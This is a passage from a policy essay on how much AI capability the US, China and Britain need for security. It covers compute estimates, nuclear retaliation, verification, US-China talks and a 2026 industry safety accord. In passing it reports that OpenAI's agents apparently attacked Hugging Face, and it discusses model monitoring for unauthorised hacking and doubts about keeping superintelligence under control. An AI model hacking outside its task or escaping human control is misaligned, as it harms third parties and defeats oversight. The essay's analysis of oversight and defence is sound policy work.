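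Ten of the 18 marks are "unknown", including every mark for essential services and small groups. None of the three countries appears to publish results from exercises on a random sample of its hospitals or water companies. China has the most reason to worry about its services, since American models lead at hacking and two of them defeated the hardened range in all 23 completed attempts. The United States and Britain face Chinese models that have so far had limited success in simulated attacks on weakly defended networks. But Peter Haigh of the NCSC thought the hardened range might be more secure than many real networks, so a margin that is safe today may not last.

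On the danger from small groups, Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that AI did not yet appear to let individuals threaten a society's survival. They admitted they had found no satisfactory response if that changed. They called the safeguards on models "notoriously brittle" and noted a deep reluctance to pay for protection against threats that may never occur.

The United States meets the aim on retaliation because no single breakthrough would defeat all of its submarines, land-based missiles and bombers. Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they warned that a country that had made one would keep it secret. American compute is also spread out. By Epoch AI's comparison, the largest data centre in the world, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, at most about 8 per cent of the American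 total.

The American posture fails the test. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes the 2025 plan as a strategy to maintain global dominance, and Trump's June 2026 memorandum promises a "decisive and enduring" advantage over all adversaries. This also weakens the American mark for striking first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if a rival believed an American project was about to defeat its nuclear deterrent, it might attack the data centres first. The site's small share of the country's chips, only 8 per cent, would not deter such a rival.

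One way to judge the aim on suppliers is to use the defensive job described earlier, in which ten AI workers watch each essential organisation's networks around the clock. Suppose Britain has 20,000 such organisations and the other two countries have the same number per person. The low assumptions below are the pessimistic ones, in which each chip does less work.

| Country | Organisations | H100-equivalents needed (middle) | H100-equivalents needed (low) | H100-equivalents left after a cut-off |
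|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100,000 | 58,000 | 770,000 | About 15 million |
| China | 400,000 | 232,000 | 3.1 million | About 1.9 million |
| United Kingdom | 20,000 | 11,600 | 154,000 | About 5,400 on public machines |

China would lose about a million rented H100-equivalents in a cut-off. It would still have eight times the compute it needs on the middle assumptions, but only about 60 per cent of it on the low ones. Its own models trail the best American ones at hacking by four to seven months, within the 12 months the standard allows. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese buyers are ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can legally get, while they build up a domestic supply. He thinks they are "probably many years behind". China may have chosen worse chips because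 Washington can withhold the better ones.

China's other marks are uncertain because its unreleased models and the survivability of its nuclear forces are secret. Its published aims are mild, but American intelligence agencies believe it intends to become the leading AI power by 2030.

Britain fails on retaliation because all its nuclear weapons are submarine-launched missiles. Generous and colleagues list new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among the problems that AI agents could attack with thousands of cheap attempts, and success would threaten all of Britain's nuclear weapons at once. An official who counted American forces under the NATO alliance would grade Britain differently.

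Britain also fails on suppliers, since its public machines have under half the chips it needs even on the middle assumptions. It could still run open-weight models, whose files nobody can take back, but the best of these are Chinese, and officials may hesitate to put them inside hospital networks. Commercial data centres in Britain could close the gap in chips if the government had the right to use them in an emergency. Britain meets the aim on posture because it presents its compute goal as research capacity.

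### Security and economic strength

Governments rarely separate security from economic strength. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* describes a declaration from Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, stating that economic security is fundamental to national security. Trump made a similar connection when he signed a law on 3 December to speed up permits for power plants and data centres. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Signs Bill To Speed Up Permitting For Energy Projects* (2026), he presented the law as a way to compete with China, and his economic advisers estimated that it could add up to half a percentage point to annual growth.

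Critics of a security-only standard can argue that the line between security and economic growth is artificial, because a country that ignores growth will eventually be unable to afford its defences.

The amounts are very different, however. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts ran about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the American defensive job would need about 0.9 gigawatts on the low assumptions. Setting aside as much compute for research and training as OpenAI used in 2025 would take another gigawatt or so. Together that is under 4 per cent of the more than 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States. Even if the defensive estimate were ten times too low, about four-fifths of that capacity would exceed what the standard requires for protection from attack, though there may be other good reasons to build it.

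Officials could apply the boundary one asset at a time, counting an economic asset if losing it would make the country fail one of the aims before it could find a replacement. A factory that makes transformers for the power grid would count, but a popular chatbot would not. The Pax Silica signatories drew a similar line when they promised stronger safeguards against the theft of AI technology that could give someone a military or intelligence advantage.

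This boundary works for planning a few years ahead. Over decades the critics are right, because a country that becomes poor will lose the engineers and tax revenue that every item on the list depends on. A security-only standard cannot determine how much growth a country should want.

### Tests that go stale

In July, Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, which owns his newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*. By September, Moonshot's model had slipped well down one ranking, and most testers still put the Chinese lag at several months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." A threshold based on any of these rankings would have needed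 rewriting twice in one summer.

The draft partly avoids this problem by specifying an attacker to withstand instead of a score to reach. Testers use the strongest model available at the time, so the exercise gets harder as models improve, but they always check whether patients still receive treatment.

Exercise results still go out of date as attacking models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the hardened range, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt they completed. If a hospital had passed an exercise against the older model, that pass would have meant very little a few months later. A fixed timetable is therefore too slow on its own. Officials could also order a new round whenever a model defeats a range that every earlier model had failed, though 145 exercises at short notice would strain any cyber agency. They could spread the exercises over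 six months, at about 24 a month, but the results would then mix tests against weaker and stronger attackers.

### Checking a rival

The naval and missile agreements depended on things that outsiders could count, and AI offers few of these. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 unanswered research questions, including how to measure the American lead. Barnett and Scher also doubt that rivals can rely on threats of sabotage to hold each other back. This would require each side to see the other's projects clearly, which is probably possible while training takes many thousands of chips but may not remain so.

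A government can check whether it meets much of the draft standard without a rival's cooperation. American auditors don't need China's help to find out whether American hospitals can withstand an attack, and the same is true of the requirements on retaliation, suppliers and small groups. The government would need to estimate how strong the rival's models are, but it could err on the high side.

The rival's opinion matters for posture and for the temptation to strike first. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and that verification has succeeded under those conditions before. That fits badly with how companies build frontier models now. OpenAI trains the models it sells to the public, and a site that serves customers by day could carry out a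 forbidden training run overnight.

Chinese models are also easier for outsiders to check than American ones. Chinese companies publish the files of many of their best models, so CAISI and AISI can test them in detail without permission from Beijing. Beijing can only judge the best American models from the outside, which gives Chinese planners a reason to assume the worst. Washington could reduce that uncertainty without handing over the files by letting Chinese testers run a fixed set of exercises on American models under supervision. This would also reveal some of the models' capabilities to a rival, and intelligence officials would surely object.

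Rivals could agree on a common aim more easily than on inspections. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to reduce the incentive for a first nuclear strike by favouring "highly survivable systems". According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists have their own version, "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on each power remaining vulnerable to the other. Both ideas are compatible with the draft's aims on retaliation and first strikes.

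### Worst-case planning

A cautious planner will assume that the rival has a secret model better than any public one and that the model will improve next month. Planners in both countries can then justify any amount of capability, so a standard meant to provide a stopping point leads to a race.

Generous and colleagues write that no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might discover, and that a country can find out only by trying. They want the American national laboratories to search for threats on a large scale. They reckon that a team of mathematicians might cost a million dollars for every promising idea about breaking codes, while agents can generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. But an outside observer could not tell a laboratory that looks for weaknesses in order to fix them from one that plans to use them, so countries that search to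 learn whether their own defences are sufficient would alarm each other.

Planners can limit the problem by fixing the worst case in advance, as McNamara did in 1966. An AI version might assume that an attacker has the rival's best public model plus 12 months of progress, with no safeguards. Twelve months is slightly longer than the 11 months scaling01 expected China to need to match Mythos Preview. Officials would revise the assumption once a year and raise it between revisions only if new evidence emerged.

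Whether the requirement then grows depends on how fast defensive work increases and how fast better algorithms reduce the compute it takes. If the work needed to hold off the assumed attacker doubles every year, while better algorithms cut the compute for the same work by two-thirds, the chips needed fall by a third each year. Britain's requirement of 11,600 H100-equivalents would drop to about 3,400 after three years, and the country could stop adding chips. If the work quadruples every year instead, the requirement rises by a third annually, reaching about 27,500 after three years, and keeps growing. Nobody has measured how fast defensive work is growing, and worst-case planners and their critics need that figure most.

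### AI that does AI research

The most serious objection to the idea of a sufficient level is the dominance doctrine's claim that small leads will grow once AI speeds up AI research. A country that was safe six months behind the leader might then be helpless a year later.

There is evidence from 2026 that AI is taking over some of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May. In September, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though its own models made these ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

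Other evidence points to slower change. Help Net Security reported that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Writing code is only part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents work on questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen at about the same yearly rate since late 2024. No tester has yet measured a lasting increase in China's lag.

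How much a leader's advantage grows depends on how much AI also speeds up the follower. In a hypothetical example, the leader is six months ahead, measured in months of progress without AI help, and AI lets it make 1.5 months of such progress every month. If the follower's slightly weaker models let it make 1.3, the lead grows to 8.4 months after a year. If the follower gets no help from AI, the lead doubles to 12 months. China has strong models of its own, so 8.4 months is the better guide for now. Tighter limits on chips and distillation would move the lead towards 12.

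Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive advantage. The leap must be sudden, because rivals can keep up with gradual progress, and the new AI must be able to defeat nuclear retaliation. The draft standard directly tests the second condition. A growing lead would make its aim for essential services harder to meet long before it threatened nuclear forces, which would give some warning. Officials could also agree to review the whole standard immediately if a measured lag passed 12 months or a leading company reported that AI did most of its research unsupervised. But if the leap took only weeks, a standard reviewed once a year would be useless, and the case for restraint beforehand would be much stronger.

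### The US–China dialogue

Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss some of this. Their officials talked about AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Xi visited the White House later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which they promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next session would take place by November.

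The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think such curbs will strain the détente.

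Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The presidents have also not said which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough. A commander who approves 200 machine recommendations an hour is barely involved in each decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that officers under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments set clear limits.

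None of these statements defines a sufficient level of capability. Bessent still wants American laboratories to keep their lead as protection against dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Shared testing methods would come closest to a way of checking whether a country had reached a sufficient level, because two governments that ran the same exercise could at least compare results. The incident channel would help with the aim on first strikes. OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face, and a government that suspected a foreign state might not wait that long. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

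### The September accord and the calls to slow down

The accord that Trump signed with six companies on 29 September sets out four layers of the companies' own controls, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, has an internal team check that monitoring, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoints an independent board committee to receive the reports. The signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, adds that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

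According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the January date. Those standards could be the accord's first thresholds, but each company would set its own, and the standards would describe how carefully it handles its models, not how well a country is protected. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the arrangements for outside assessment a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

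The government has one power of its own to check models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that Trump's June order gives officials up to 30 days with a powerful new model before its developer releases it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. If defenders could start work at once and fixed half of their remaining weaknesses every three months, they would fix about 10 per cent in 14 days, 21 per cent in 30 days and half in 90 days. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the final order an important step.

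Some people want development itself to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's speed and seeking international cooperation, but he did not say how much capability is enough. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to accept evaluators too, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The draft's aim on posture requires checking whether a company has a hidden project, which embedded evaluators could do.

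In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" that might stifle the technology. Ansari's ban comes closest to defining a level of capability, since it sets a ceiling for every country, but she did not say how to detect a breach. Barnett and Scher, who also favour a halt, want governments to develop ways to monitor chips and stop AI work before they need them, but do not specify which chips to monitor.
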